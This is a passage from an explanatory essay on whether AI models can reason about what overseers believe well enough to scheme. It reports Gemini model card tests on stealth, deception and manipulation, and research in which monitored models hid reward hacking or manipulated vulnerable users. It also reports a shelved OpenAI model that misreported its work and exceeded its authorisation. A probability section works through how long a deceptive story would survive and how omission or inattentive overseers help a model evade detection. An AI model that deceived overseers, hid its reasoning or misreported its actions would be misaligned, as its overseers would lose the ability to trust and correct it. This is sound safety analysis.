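The next version improved in only one of the two abilities, situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other situational awareness tests were inconsistent, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. The model still scored below the level at which Google DeepMind would investigate further.

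Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause it. If they are right, the tendency to deceive appeared before the skills that would make it dangerous.

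In Google DeepMind's manipulation tests, more frequent attempts to influence people also did not clearly lead to more success. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated conversations, but a study with 610 people found no statistically significant difference in how successfully the two models changed beliefs and behaviour.

None of these tests measures belief reasoning separately. A model might fail a stealth test because it misjudges what an overseer knows, because it plans badly, or because it doesn't understand how the checks work. The low scores therefore can't show which missing ability caused them.

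### How training could fit lies to an overseer

Stick insects are hard for birds to spot because birds ate the ones they noticed, and the others had offspring. Post-training can likewise leave a model giving explanations that a grader lets pass, but this process doesn't require the model to represent what the grader believes.

Shi and colleagues describe two results that fit this account. In work by Baker and colleagues, developers used a monitor of models' written reasoning as part of training. The models kept exploiting flaws in their reward but learned to write reasoning that obscured this. In a 2025 experiment by Williams and colleagues (not the Williams who studied children's lies), models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while treating others properly. These models responded to differences between listeners, as a strategic deceiver would, but they could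 have done so by recognising how vulnerable users tend to write, without working out what any of them believed.

Chen and colleagues describe research in which programmers train simple agents to mislead an observer about the agents' goals. The reward depends partly on what the observer would conclude from the agent's actions, so the observer's beliefs are part of the reward calculation whether or not the trained agent represents them.

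This argument is strongest when the overseers stay the same. A stick insect is easy to see on a white wall, and similarly, a model whose explanations suit one auditor may be exposed by a new one who has read different documents. In a related distinction, Shi and colleagues argue that the training data limit deception that arises as a side effect of training, while only a model's abilities limit strategic deception. A schemer facing unfamiliar overseers would therefore gain much more from belief reasoning than one whose overseers stayed the same.

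Training with many different overseers could blur the distinction. The model might learn a separate habit for each kind of overseer. Or it might learn to track what each overseer knows, if that is easier, and so acquire belief reasoning from the rewards. A test like the one with Marta and the wine, in which the overseer learns something new, could show which it had learned.

### Written reasoning in place of working memory

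Limited working memory makes it hard for a young child to keep up a lie, but a model can write things down. Before answering the auditor, it can list what it has told her and what it has told the manager. Chen and colleagues expect models to get better at maintaining false stories as they gain longer inputs and separate memory stores. This is plausible, but they cite an earlier survey by Park and colleagues rather than measurements of their own.

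Written reasoning can also help a model work out what others believe, because the model can go through events in turn and note who was present at each. But the notes depend on the model's judgement. If it wrongly concludes that the auditor never saw the February email, a perfect record of its own answers won't correct the mistake.

Google DeepMind's results suggest that working memory was not the only obstacle. Gemini 3 Pro could reason in writing and reflect on its plans during the stealth tests, but it solved only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode was no better at stealth.

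A schemer that uses written reasoning as a substitute for memory also runs a risk that a child doesn't. Developers can often read a model's reasoning, but nobody can see what a child is keeping in mind. Google DeepMind checked Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning with two automatic measures and rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the final output. It concluded that the reasoning is accurate in practice on tasks the model can't do without reasoning. A long, complicated deception would probably be such a task.

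Google DeepMind warns that readable reasoning may be fragile. The experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests one reason, since rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning can teach it to hide evidence of misbehaviour. When training Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind penalised overlong reasoning but, with minor exceptions, did not use the reasoning to calculate other rewards. If developers stopped taking this precaution, written reasoning could help a model scheme without revealing the scheme.

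### Why reliability matters more than first appearance

A schemer has to keep its whole story believable, while a simple lie has to work only once. Suppose people question the supplier model in 20 independent exchanges, and it has the same probability p of handling each one correctly. The probability that it handles all 20 correctly is p²⁰, which is 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99.

| Chance of handling one exchange | All of 5 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
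|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy from 95% to 99% per exchange more than doubles a schemer's chance of success over 20 exchanges and raises it about sixtyfold over 100, although the two scores would look nearly the same on most benchmarks. Researchers often say that a model has acquired an ability once it passes a level such as 80%, but a model at that level would get through 20 exchanges only about once in 87 attempts. The date on which an ability first appears is therefore weak evidence of when a model could rely on it for scheming.

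Outside testers similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro was more capable of sabotaging AI research in simulations than earlier Gemini models, but that it did not consistently succeed when the task was complex and took many steps.

By the same calculation, belief reasoning would matter most on the questions that depend on what the questioner has learned. Suppose that five of the 20 questions are of this kind, and that the other 15 are routine and the model always handles them well. If the model correctly judges what the questioner has learned 70% of the time, the story holds in only 17% of cases (0.7⁵), even though the model handles more than nine exchanges in ten well. Seventy per cent is realistic, given models' scores in *OmniToM* for labelling who had access to a piece of information.

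A mistake exposes a scheming model only if someone notices it. If the model slips in 5% of exchanges and its overseers notice one slip in five, they catch it in 1% of exchanges, and its story again has an 82% chance of surviving. Inattentive overseers would help the model as much as cutting its error rate from 5% to 1%.

Real exchanges are not independent, and this can greatly change how often a whole story holds. Two models could each handle 95% of exchanges correctly in stories of 20 exchanges. If the first gets every exchange wrong in 5% of its stories and makes no mistakes in the rest, 95% of its stories hold. If the second makes exactly one mistake in every story, none of its stories hold.

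Some of the dependence between answers would help a schemer. If it correctly understands what the auditor has read, it will probably get all the questions that depend on this right, and its mistakes will be concentrated in the stories where it has misunderstood. Other kinds of dependence would hurt it, because every false answer adds a claim that later answers have to fit. A slip may also make the auditor suspicious, so that she asks harder questions or compares notes with the manager. Researchers therefore have to test whole conversations with persistent questioners to find out how long a model can keep up a story, because they cannot calculate this from scores on separate questions.

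A schemer could try to lower the risk of detection by saying less. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that withholds facts, or frames true ones misleadingly, is harder to detect than one that states falsehoods. All 50 benchmarks in their survey test fabrication, but only 18% test omission and only three address misleading framing. Leaving something out may require little understanding of the listener. Misleading someone with a true statement probably requires more understanding than an ordinary lie does, because it works only if the listener draws the wrong conclusion.

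Early, unreliable abilities could still be dangerous if a model could fail without consequences. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a model that made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But an exposed attempt may lead developers to examine every copy of the model, so a scheming model could rarely count on getting 100 attempts.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

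In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

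The published accounts rely largely on the *Journal*'s report and give few details of the tests, but they show that a newer model can behave less honestly than the one it replaces, even when it is better at its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had improved at finishing tasks. Training that rewards finishing tasks might also reward falsely claiming to have finished them, but nobody has shown that this happened here. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still has to find the cause, and it will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

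An inaccurate report also does not establish scheming, which requires a hidden goal. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google researchers conclude that current Gemini models do not seem to have coherent hidden goals, although prompts can lead them to scheme in sophisticated ways.

The accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't describe how well it reasons about beliefs. It may have misreported its work because such reports had earned rewards, because it lost track of what it had done, or because it worked out what the user would believe and couldn't check. OpenAI could investigate the last possibility by varying whether the user has a full record of the model's actions. Even if the false reports stopped when the user had the record, the model might only have learned in training to be accurate whenever a prompt mentions one.
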